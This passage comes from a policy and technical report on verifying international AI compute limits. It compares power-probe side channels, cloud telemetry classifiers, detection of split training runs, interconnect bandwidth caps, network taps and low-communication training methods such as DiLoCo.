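An inspector who can reach the servers could measure each chip's power directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded the current ten million times a second. They collected 930 ordinary traces of five seconds each: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work such as sorting. The AI traces came from 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A classifier sorted traces into the three classes with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training".

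This method relies on a different signal from the tracker's. The probe does not pick up variations slower than 34 Hz, so it cannot detect the once-a-second swing directly, and a chip working alone has no other chips to wait for. The clearest sign of training came when the chip updated the model's weights. Memory speed probably limits that stage more than computing speed does, so the chip draws less power and produces a distinctive pattern. Most of the useful information was at fairly low frequencies, and accuracy was still 95 per cent at about 38,000 readings a second, a rate that a much simpler recorder could manage.

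Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces covered only forward passes like those in prompt processing, with no token generation. Generation depends mainly on memory speed, as the weight update probably does, so it may be harder to distinguish from training than the forward passes they tested. Their results also come from one chip, and the power pattern could differ on other hardware or in a run that spans thousands of chips.

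Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested each disguise on classifiers that had learned from the other three. The classifiers detected at least 99 per cent of the traces for three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent for the fourth. An additional rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but caused some extra false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set the rule. As with the facility meter, evasion was possible but had a serious drawback, because the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent in the models for which they report the slowdown.

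The operator's software can't alter the probe's readings, as it could those a chip reports about itself. But full coverage of a hall of 10,000 chips would require 10,000 probes and people to maintain them.

Inspectors could catch a large run by measuring only a sample of the chips. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips, 50 randomly placed probes would all miss it only about once in 200 times, assuming that each probe correctly identified the work on its chip. The operator must not be able to predict which chips will be measured, so the inspectors would have to move the probes without warning or hide their positions. Fifty probes would also produce 864,000 five-second traces a day. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce more than 800 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need to combine many traces before acting on any of them.

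## What a cloud provider can tell from its own records

A cloud provider already measures how customers use its machines, because it has to bill them and keep the equipment working, whereas an inspector has to install probes. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers act as record keepers, storing what they collect and handing it over when the law requires, and as verifiers, checking whether a customer's work matches what the customer has declared. How useful they are as verifiers depends on how well they can tell training from inference without reading the customer's code or data.

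### What the provider already holds

The simplest record is the order. From the number of chips and the length of the rental, a provider can calculate the most computing the customer could have done:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × time

An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so 500 of them can't exceed 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days. The provider could use the bill alone to rule out a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations on those machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent of peak speed, for a run of 10<sup>26</sup>. That looks too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at the same percentage of the chip's usual 16-bit rating of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Few customers rent clusters of either size, so the provider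 would have only a few to examine.

The order sets only an upper limit, because the customer may have left the chips idle or used them for inference or to train many small models. Readings from the cluster can narrow this down. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told the researchers that they often already collect such readings to understand their customers' workloads.

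Network counters are especially useful when they record which servers exchange data and when, because that pattern helps distinguish gradient exchanges from transfers of cached context. The provider also meters data entering and leaving the cluster. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that a frontier training run will exchange little data with the internet, unlike a cluster that serves outside users.

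| Record | What it helps to establish | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment details | Who is responsible for the work | False details or a front company |
| Order and bill | Most computing possible; whether there is a fast backend | Splitting the order among accounts |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines work together, and in what pattern | Changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
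| Traffic into and out of the cluster | Whether it serves users or works with another cluster | Adding fake user traffic |
| Chip telemetry | How hard each chip works, and in what rhythm | Changing the workload, or falsifying the readings |

*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests how a provider could combine these records. The provider would list the few hardware configurations it offers that can train a frontier model efficiently, then record known examples of training and inference on each. Customers who wanted one of these configurations would have to prove their identity and declare what they planned to do. Software would compare the declaration with the readings, and staff would follow up on doubtful cases.

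### What the law requires

In June 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that American law did not oblige cloud providers to verify their customers or share such information with the government. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 that would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models. Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* notes that both the Trump and Biden administrations have proposed "know your customer" rules of this kind, modelled on those for banks.

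The main proposal in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls on advanced chips to their use through the cloud. In January, the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and on 30 July it was still moving through Congress (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). If the Commerce Department issued rules under the act, providers would have to verify that their buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

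These checks concern who the customer is, and a provider could carry them out without learning whether an approved customer was training a model or running one. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that the Senate version covers customers who rent bare machines to train a model, but not the same customers when they train on a managed platform. There, the provider runs more of the software and so probably knows more about the job.

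Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used or will use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests checking developers' figures against cloud providers' records. Honest estimates by different methods can differ by a factor of two, but the study would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance.

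About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so compelling providers to hand over records would often require other countries' cooperation. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest considering a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their providers for records as proof of compliance. The scheme would help honest developers, but one hiding a training run would have no reason to ask for the records.

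### Nine counters on each chip

The best test of chip telemetry so far is in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which used nine counters available on every recent Nvidia GPU. They measure computing activity, memory activity, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to its host server. Reading them once a second does not measurably slow the GPU's work.

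The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. They cut the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including average power and how regularly the readings repeated. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 400 decision trees, then classified each window as training or something else. They always tested it on runs excluded from its training data.

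The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It detected 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. It detected disguised training less reliably when its own training data had no examples of that kind of disguise.

The readings have to cover a period of time because a single reading can be ambiguous. In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari measured how much arithmetic 286 non-training configurations performed for each byte they moved to or from memory, and 101 of them fell within the range for training. Prompt processing at high numerical precision was almost identical to training by this measure. Changes in power and memory use over several seconds helped separate the two, and accuracy was still 98.15 per cent with five-second windows.

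A provider's customers will run programs that the classifier has never seen, but in the main test it could have learned from other runs of the same program. When the researchers withheld one ordinary program at a time from training, average accuracy was slightly lower, at 97.6 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary work stayed above 99 per cent when the classifier was tested on one GPU model after learning only from the other eight.

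A larger uncertainty is how the classifier would perform in a real data centre. All the tests ran on single machines with at most eight GPUs. None involved an inference service with many simultaneous users, the permitted workload a provider would most often have to recognise, so the false-alarm rate for such services could be higher or lower than in the tests.

The nine counters also leave out traffic between servers, which is some of the best evidence this kind of provider has. Rahman and Tajdari write that the classifier learned to recognise gradient exchanges over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. None of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier must have detected these exchanges indirectly, through their effect on other readings. A provider that added its network counters might do better, but the study did not test that combination.

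### From 30-second windows to customers

Suppose a provider has 1,000 clusters, 20 of which are secretly training models, and checks one window from each. At the published rates, the classifier would correctly flag about 20 clusters (98.9 per cent of 20) and wrongly flag about 30 (3.06 per cent of 980). Only 40 per cent of the alarms would be correct. In the study, 97.4 per cent of the flagged windows were training, but the published rates imply that training made up more than half of all the windows.

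The provider would watch each cluster for months. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at the published false-positive rate, an honest customer's chip would produce about 88 false flags a day. The provider would have to combine windows before acting, and how much that helps depends on why the classifier makes mistakes.

If the classifier's mistakes were independent from one window to the next, the provider could check five windows from each cluster and raise an alarm only if the classifier flagged at least three. The expected number of false alarms would fall from 30 to about 0.3, and the provider would still catch virtually all of the 20 training runs. But if the classifier wrongly flagged the same 30 clusters every time because their software always resembled training, all 30 false alarms would remain even after months of readings.

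Real mistakes probably lie between these extremes. The study's runs averaged less than three minutes, which is too short to show where. A provider could find out by recording known customers' inference services for several weeks and counting how many the classifier kept flagging.

Comparing chips has the same limitation. If errors were independent, the classifier would flag about 306 of the 10,000 chips in an inference cluster during any one window, compared with 9,890 if all of them were training. But chips in an inference cluster often run the same program, so if the classifier mislabels that program as training on one chip, it may do so on thousands.

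Some of the alarms would be accurate but unhelpful. If 200 of the 980 other clusters were fine-tuning small models with the provider's knowledge, the classifier would correctly label that work as training, and the provider would have almost 200 more alarms to sort through. The provider could dismiss many of them by checking the size of each order, because a few chips used for an afternoon can't have pretrained a frontier model.

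Looking at the orders first would work better still. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 clusters were large enough for a forbidden run, and these included all 20 offenders. Checking one window from each of the 100 would produce about 20 correct alarms and only two or three false ones. There would be fewer false alarms because the provider would no longer apply the same classifier to the 900 customers who could not have broken the rule.

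### Work divided among accounts and providers

A developer could evade a screen based on size by splitting a training run into smaller orders. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this with structuring in finance, where criminals break a large payment into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. The developer could run the parts one after another, passing a partly trained model from one provider to the next, or run them at the same time and combine their updates.

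*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect training runs that have been split into smaller jobs. The method compares each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers. It classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three thresholds, and as potentially training if it exceeds only one or two. It then adds up each customer's suspect jobs, including consecutive jobs and simultaneous ones that exchange a lot of data. A large enough total triggers an inspection of the customer. Because small jobs can add up to a large run, the paper suggests setting the total-operations threshold at 10<sup>24</sup> per job to enforce a rule at 10<sup>26</sup>.

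This method depends on identity checks. A developer who needed 38,000 H100s for 90 days could spread them over 400 accounts with 95 chips each. Each account would perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, well below the first threshold, and its speed would be far too low to attract attention. Each job could still be flagged as possible training if it used a fast network between servers, but no one would know to add the jobs up to 10<sup>26</sup> operations without knowing that the accounts belonged to the same developer. Providers would therefore have to find out who ultimately owned each customer and pool their reports, perhaps through a regulator and with code numbers in place of names.

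Seferis and Fist consider pooling practical because they expect fewer than ten providers to be able to host frontier training. But many smaller companies could rent out a cluster of 95 chips, so a developer who divided the work finely enough could rent from companies outside that group. The method would also flag many large inference customers, who may exceed the same thresholds. Seferis and Fist accept those extra inspections in order to miss fewer training runs. They support the method with arguments about each type of evasion but have not tested it on real workloads.

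Parts that train simultaneously leave another trace, because their updates have to cross the provider's boundary. With ordinary training and ten-second steps, each replica of the 671-billion-parameter model would send about 268 GB/s. Experiments that Seferis and Fist cite reduced communication by a factor of 500, though only for models with up to a billion parameters. The same reduction would cut each replica's traffic to 0.5 GB/s, or about 46 TB a day, which is still more than 350 times the text traffic of a 72-chip inference server. Seferis and Fist expect these exchanges to occur at regular intervals, but they concede that their method would fail if the parts could train almost independently.

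When a developer trains a model in consecutive parts at different providers, the parts are harder to connect by traffic. The developer has to move the partly trained model only once per change of provider, and its weights take up 1.34 TB, about the size of an ordinary backup. Pooled records of who rented large clusters, and when, would be much better evidence in that case.

### When the provider does not control the evidence

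Chip telemetry is less trustworthy when the customer controls the whole machine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that an ordinary cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the operating system. A customer who rents a bare machine installs the operating system and could falsify the readings or stop the software that collects them. The provider would still have the bill, the switch counters and the power drawn by the server or rack, none of which pass through the customer's software.

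Power readings from outside the GPU can also expose some disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's power readings with a plug-in meter's during 49 workloads on a desktop computer. The two agreed well for ordinary work, but some disguised training made the CPU work much harder, and only the meter could detect this.

Provider records are weakest as independent evidence when the provider trains its own models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell cloud computing and develop AI. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the records may be less useful when the developer and provider belong to the same company. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes applying the same rules to internal work, so that a company could not avoid them by claiming to have no customer. This would ensure that the records exist, but the company would still be reporting on itself. A regulator who doubted the records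 would need monitoring equipment that the company could not tamper with.

### Privacy

Customers may object to their cloud provider monitoring their work for a regulator. *Governing Through the Cloud* responds that only a few large companies would qualify for close checks, and that laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. But companies also have trade secrets, and some rent machines from a competitor.

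Rahman and Tajdari reply that the nine counters measure power, temperature and activity without access to the model's weights, its training data or the customer's code. Their results suggest that these measurements are usually enough to tell training from inference, at least on the machines they tested. A provider would need access to code or data, or special hardware that can prove facts about them, only to answer more detailed questions, such as which dataset the customer used.

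Readings can reveal information even when they contain no content. Rahman and Tajdari cite an experiment in which researchers worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Counters read once a second are much coarser, but a competitor could still use them to learn when a company started a large run and how long it lasted. The provider already knows much of this from the bill, so the main new risk comes from sharing the readings. Providers could reduce that risk by keeping the raw readings to themselves and giving the regulator only the classifier's result, the estimated number of operations and a customer code.

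## How inspectors could check or limit the network

An inspector who doubts a company's records could limit how its chips work together instead of trying to determine what they are computing. The main proposal is an interconnect limit, which caps the data rate between pods. The cap would leave enough bandwidth for users' requests but make exchanging gradients impractically slow. Inspectors could enforce it without seeing any code, weights or prompts, because they would only need to measure how many bytes cross a link.

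### From fixed sets to capped pods

The idea began in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute, in which Kulp and colleagues discussed making and selling chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast links to each other that nobody could easily connect to other chips. That wouldn't affect chips already in use, so Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to existing data centres. The operator would divide its chips into pods of 128, the number that held each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its pretraining. Links inside a pod would stay fast, but each pod would connect to everything else through a physical switch with two settings, 1 Mbit/s (125 kB/s) for normal use and about 400 Gbit/s for occasional large transfers.

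Scher and Thiergart derived the lower setting from Llama's published figures. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send 131 GB/s of gradients. For inference, they scaled up a measured speed of 5,000 prompt tokens per second on 16 GPUs and got 85 kB/s per pod. They then assumed that low-communication training could cut the gradient traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 MB/s. A cap of 125 kB/s is about a hundredth of that, so even this kind of training would take roughly 100 times as long, while inference would still fit under the cap. They present the figures as an illustration and describe the allowance for low-communication training as a large source of error.

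The cap also has to work against a developer who splits one model across many pods, which would then exchange activations instead of gradients. Scher and Thiergart consider a model split across 128 pods and designed to send little data, with 5,000 numbers per token at each boundary. The cap would limit it to 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that to 1,250, the run would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

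All of this assumes that every byte leaving a pod crosses the capped link. Readings from the link can't confirm this, so enforcing the cap depends on physical inspection. Inspectors would trace the cables, check the switch settings, return at random times and use cameras between visits. They would also have to monitor the supply of approved network equipment, because a cable that looks slow might have been built to be fast. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal screen that blocks radio signals, in case someone has hidden a transmitter inside.

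A single overlooked 400 Gbit/s port could defeat the cap, because it can carry 400,000 times as much data as the 125 kB/s link. Nvidia's 72-chip racks normally have a backend network card for every chip. Inspectors could more easily verify that those cards have been removed, or their ports sealed, than that nobody ever plugs in a cable.

The arrangement is also easy to reverse. Scher and Thiergart see this as partly an advantage, because governments could lift the limits if large training runs became safe. But a state that left the agreement could restore its fast links just as easily. Inspectors would probably notice, though they could not prevent it.

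### A prototype with four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small version of this system in 2026. They rented two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link, and recorded the traffic between them under different workloads.

Training produced an average of 1 to 3 GB/s of network traffic for both an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model and a small mixture-of-experts model. Answering text requests produced about 10 kB/s. Generating one image every two seconds caused peaks near 700 kB/s, while video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. The proposed limit of 1 MB/s separated all the inference from all the training once the models had been loaded.

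In one low-communication test run, each of the two servers trained alone for 500 steps before they combined their results. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still reached 150 to 200 MB/s, and the alarm flagged the run.

Unlike an alarm, a hard cap limits how fast a run can send data. At 1 MB/s, the ordinary run would take about 116 days to send its 10 TB, while the low-communication run would take only 28 hours to send its 100 GB. The ordinary run needed less than an hour and a half to send its data at 2 GB/s, so the cap would have slowed the low-communication run by a factor of about 20. That is a large slowdown, but well short of the hundredfold one that Scher and Thiergart aimed for. A larger model would have more data to exchange, so the cap would slow it more.

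The inference tests were also easier than real cases, because the models fitted inside one server and the link carried little besides requests and replies.

The weakest part of the prototype is its monitor, a program that ran on the servers it was supposed to watch. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because an operator could make it report false numbers. It took readings only every 15 seconds and covered only the links used in the tests. A second alarm, set off by more than 2 GB in an hour, helped cover the gaps between readings. A treaty would need a limiter on hardware that inspectors control. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that enforces limits with separate network processors instead of software on the main server.

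### A looser cap with random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a design with a much looser cap and a second barrier. Each pod is a rack of 72 GPUs with a link capped at 1 Gbit/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Pods can't contact each other directly. Every request has to pass through a router that picks a pod at random, so the sender can't choose which pod receives it.

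Random routing makes it hard to train a model too big for one pod. Lucid considers a developer who wants to train a model with 60 trillion parameters on racks designed to serve one with 6 trillion. With the extra data that training has to keep in memory, the larger model would fill at least 16 pods, each holding a different part. Every token would pass through the parts in order and back again, crossing between pods 30 times. But a message meant for the next part would reach a pod that held it only about once in 16 attempts, and each failed attempt would use up some other pod's allowance. Lucid estimates the slowdown as:

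slowdown = tokens per second per pod without limits × crossings per token × bytes per crossing / (chance of reaching the right part × cap in bytes per second)

With Lucid's figures, the slowdown is 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 / (1/16 × 125,000,000), or about 1,500. If the developer could compress the data to a quarter of its size, the slowdown would be about 370, which Lucid rounds down to "approximately 350x". With that slowdown, a run that would otherwise take 440 pods three months would take 10,000 pods about four years.

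This figure should be treated with caution. Lucid is developing the product, and nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it, though the firm says it is working on a version for outside experts to attack. Anthropic's AI system Claude generated the appendix that contains the calculation. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce, but the starting speed looks too high. It is 40 per cent of 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second per chip, a rating that Nvidia gives for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. Ordinary training does not benefit from this, and using the normal rating would halve the slowdown, to about 185.

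The appendix also gives lower estimates. The slowdown falls to about 140 if two unproven techniques both work, one for compressing the data further and one for building an unusually narrow model. It falls to about 25 if the operator can choose which pods sit behind which router, and so group pods that hold the same part of the model. To prevent this, Lucid proposes that auditors assign the pods at random and reshuffle them regularly. The estimate of "at least 350" therefore holds only under particular conditions, which inspectors would have to enforce.

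Lucid also limits its claim to models larger than those the pods are built to serve. Random routing helps less the closer the forbidden model is to that size, and it doesn't help at all against training inside one pod.

### Why the proposed caps differ so much

The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a fourth figure, 100 kB/s for a rack with the computing power of about 100 H100s. The table converts all four proposals to the same unit. The last column gives the time needed to send one copy of the gradient for the 671-billion-parameter model.

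| Proposal | Chips behind the cap | Cap, kB/s | Cap per chip, kB/s | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 | 1 | 124 days |
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | About 100 | 100 | 1 | 155 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1,000 | 500 | 16 days |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125,000 | 1,700 | 3 hours |

All four caps would stop ordinary training, which sends twice this amount every ten seconds or so. Even the loosest cap would make it about 2,000 times slower. The choice of cap matters much more for low-communication training, which needs far fewer exchanges.

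The caps differ largely because their designers made different assumptions about how many tokens a rack processes during honest inference. The essay divides the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed each month by its roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, which gives about 6,000 tokens per second for each rack, or 20 kB/s. But this is an average over the whole company, whose chips also train models and sometimes sit idle. Lucid starts from a rack of newer chips reading prompts as fast as it can, at about 450,000 tokens per second. It then triples the text traffic to allow for encryption and formatting, adds room for images, and doubles the result.

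Formatting can push an inference service's traffic over a cap. Scher and Thiergart count 17 bits, about two bytes, per token, but chat services often send each token separately, with labels that tell the user's software what it is. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows 250 bytes per token for this, and estimates that 256 GPUs serving a DeepSeek model would send 96 MB/s. That is about 375 kB/s per chip, hundreds of times more than the two strictest caps permit. An operator could comply by sending bare tokens out of the pod and adding the labels afterwards, but it would have to rebuild part of its service.

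Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit is the hardest to apply elsewhere, because they based it on traffic between two small servers. They estimate that a busy 72-chip server would need 1.4 MB/s for text alone, which exceeds the limit.

A strict cap therefore leaves a wide safety margin in case training methods improve, but it rules out some legitimate services. In the prototype, two GPUs generating images peaked at more than five times the rate that Scher and Thiergart would allow for 128 chips. They suggest restricting most pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Lucid's cap would disrupt honest operators less, but it relies heavily on the random router.

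### What network taps can prove

Caps limit how much data crosses a link, whereas a network tap records the data so that inspectors can check what it was. A passive tap on an optical fibre diverts a little of the light and lets the rest through. An active tap receives the data and retransmits it.

Giving inspectors the data itself would expose the operator's secrets. Cankaya's taps would instead give them a hash of each piece of traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The operator keeps the originals. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared job and compares the results. If the operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random checks will include at least one of them is:

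1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of including one.

What this proves depends on where the taps are. The table gives Cankaya's cost estimates as a share of the data centre's cost.

| Location of tap | What it can record | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the outside world | Prompts, answers, commands and files | Under 0.01% |
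| Links to storage | Datasets read, models loaded and saved | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between chips | Gradients, activations, cached context | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside racks | Little, without the manufacturer's help | No estimate |

External taps are cheap because little data leaves the building. Cankaya estimates that the parts for a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even allowing for 100 times the estimated inference traffic, compared with $9.3 billion for a data centre of similar design. The estimate excludes the cost of developing the taps and paying inspectors. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar equipment, so the main uncertainty is whether it would withstand a government determined to cheat.

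Taps between pods would give the most direct evidence of training, because that is where replicas exchange gradients. The traffic is too heavy to record in full, so Cankaya proposes random samples. Samples should be enough to detect a long run. A 90-day run with ten-second steps exchanges gradients nearly 800,000 times, so a tap that recorded one exchange in 10,000 would still capture about 80.

But gradients don't always leave the pod. Cankaya points out that some of Google's pods contain more than 9,000 chips, so an entire frontier training run might fit inside one pod, and its gradients would never pass through a tap at the pod's edge. Copper links are also becoming a bigger obstacle to tapping as manufacturers connect more chips inside each rack. Cankaya expects tapping them to require the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation.

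The operator also needs to be confident that the tap doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector that the operator hasn't tampered with it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that neither side has to take on trust. Optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, and let each side check the other's components. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule and overwrites unused parts of each packet's header with random numbers that the two sides generate together. This removes most opportunities to hide messages in the timing or the headers. The researchers have specified the gateway but not built it.

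The gateway is meant to stop the operator from sending the results of secret work out of the building unrecorded. It doesn't directly show whether a facility is training a model, because it sits on the links to the outside world. An operator could still leak information through the model's output, because re-running an AI model does not always reproduce exactly the same text and data could be hidden in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 Mbit/s this way, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days. They expect that making inference exactly reproducible would largely prevent this.

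Caps are therefore the more direct way to prevent large-scale training, and taps are better for checking what work the chips did. The two can be combined. Lucid presents its design as a first phase that governments could introduce quickly while they develop taps and the secure facilities for re-running jobs.

### The burden on honest operators

The strictest caps would make a data centre unusable if applied constantly. At 125 kB/s, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Even at Lucid's 1 Gbit/s, a 6 TB model would take 13 hours. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let each pod use its fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, Llama 3.1 405B would load in about 16 seconds.

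Pods could also exchange training results in those 16 seconds, so inspectors would have to control what crosses the link. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights first to a server that the inspectors trust, which would confirm that the weights belong to an approved model before passing them to the pod. Hardware that carries data only into the pod would add protection, because training also requires each pod to send its results out.

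AI agents that use tools would be harder to accommodate. Lucid's pods are allowed only to answer inference requests. To search the web or run a program, a model has to send the instruction out of the pod, and the result comes back through the random router as a new request. That request will probably reach a different pod, which has no cached context for the conversation and has to process it again from the beginning. An agent that used 50 tools during a 100,000-token conversation could make the pods process about 5 million tokens, most of them repeats. Lucid says the effect on performance needs more research. Researchers who debug software or fine-tune models inside the pods would have to move that work elsewhere.

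Strict limits conflict with efficient inference when a model spans several racks. The chips exchange far too much data for any of the proposed caps, so all the racks would have to belong to one pod. Operators who separate prompt processing from generation would also have to keep both in one pod, because one MiniMax server sends 60 Gbit/s of cached context, 60 times Lucid's allowance for a whole rack. Inspectors could permit larger pods, but each pod could then train a larger model on its own.

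### Thresholds, hidden links and hidden sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which a pod of 128 H100s could reach in three months without sending any data across the capped link. To enforce that limit, inspectors would also have to check the work inside each pod. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a single pod would need about 25 years to reach it, and the cap on the link would be a serious obstacle.

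This is one reason the draft treaty does not exempt small clusters. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Every pod in the table of caps except the two-GPU prototype would therefore need monitoring, even if its links were slow. Other proposals set higher thresholds. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence from 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second (roughly 100 H100s), and Aguirre from 10<sup>18</sup> (roughly 1,000 H100s).

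Inside a declared site, the danger is an undeclared link that bypasses the cap or the tap, and faster links are more dangerous. A pod would need about 124 Mbit/s to send one copy of the 671-billion-parameter model's gradient in a day. Faint signals sent through the power supply or by changes in temperature are far too slow for that, though they could carry a short message. A hidden radio or an extra cable could be fast enough. Scher and Thiergart warn that a pod could join a distributed training run with a 500 Mbit/s link, which they compare to the speed of a 5G phone. Inspectors who are worried about training should therefore look first for network cards, cables and antennas.

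Checks at a declared site cannot reveal chips elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most sites with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, because cooling towers look out of place on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. If the owner tries to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape detection. At the efficiency assumed in the draft treaty, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about four months.

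Hidden chips could also make declared chips more useful to a country that cheats. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* supposes that a country keeps 5 per cent of its computing power secret, and notes that intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of 15 per cent. It argues that bandwidth caps alone might then barely slow reinforcement learning, because the declared chips could do the inference while the secret ones updated the weights.

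The best protection against hidden sites is to track chips from the factory. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored facility, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began. That search could be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million frontier AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after investigators had traced all they could.

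## Whether an inference fleet could pretrain a frontier model

An interconnect limit is worth imposing only if a company could otherwise use its inference fleet for pretraining. Ordinary commercial fleets have no such limit, and many need no conversion because their halls already have a backend network. The harder case is the frontend-only hall of 65,536 chips from the earlier equipment comparison. It has 910 racks of 72 chips, and each rack reliably gets about 900 Gbit/s across the hall.

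The owner could leave the wiring alone and use low-communication training, in which groups of chips train separately and synchronise rarely. This saves equipment but may waste computation. The owner could instead add a backend network and train in the usual way, which relies on proven methods but takes a lot of equipment and labour.

### How separate groups of chips train one model

Most current low-communication methods build on the one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*. They divide the chips into groups, which later papers call learners. Each learner trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data. It may contain a single replica, or several that exchange gradients in the ordinary way. One round has four stages:

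1. All learners start from the same shared weights.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps without contacting the others.
3. Each learner subtracts its new weights from the shared ones. The learners average these differences to get the outer gradient:

   outer gradient = average of (shared weights − learner's weights after H steps)

4. An outer optimiser uses this average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

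The outer optimiser has momentum, so it carries over part of its earlier updates. This gives much better models than averaging the learners' weights. With 500 steps per round, the learners communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues reported that training with eight learners worked as well as ordinary training on a widely used collection of web text.

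DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once at the end of each round, so the links need high peak capacity. *Streaming DiLoCo* divides the model into fragments and synchronises them at different times. The learners keep training while a fragment is in transit, and a delay of a few steps makes little difference to the model's quality. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that these changes, together with sending four bits per number, cut bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary training requires.

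In both methods, a slow or broken learner holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this dependence. A program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared weights. At each step, it collects one of the model's 24 fragments from the learners, updates it and sends it back. The syncer can proceed with one learner's contribution but waits briefly for more if there is time. When it averages the contributions, learners that have processed more text count for more.

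When the learners ran on two generations of Google's chips with different speeds, the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7 without the brief wait, but only to 37.0 with it, and no learner was idle. An inference fleet that has grown over several years would probably have a similar mixture of chips.

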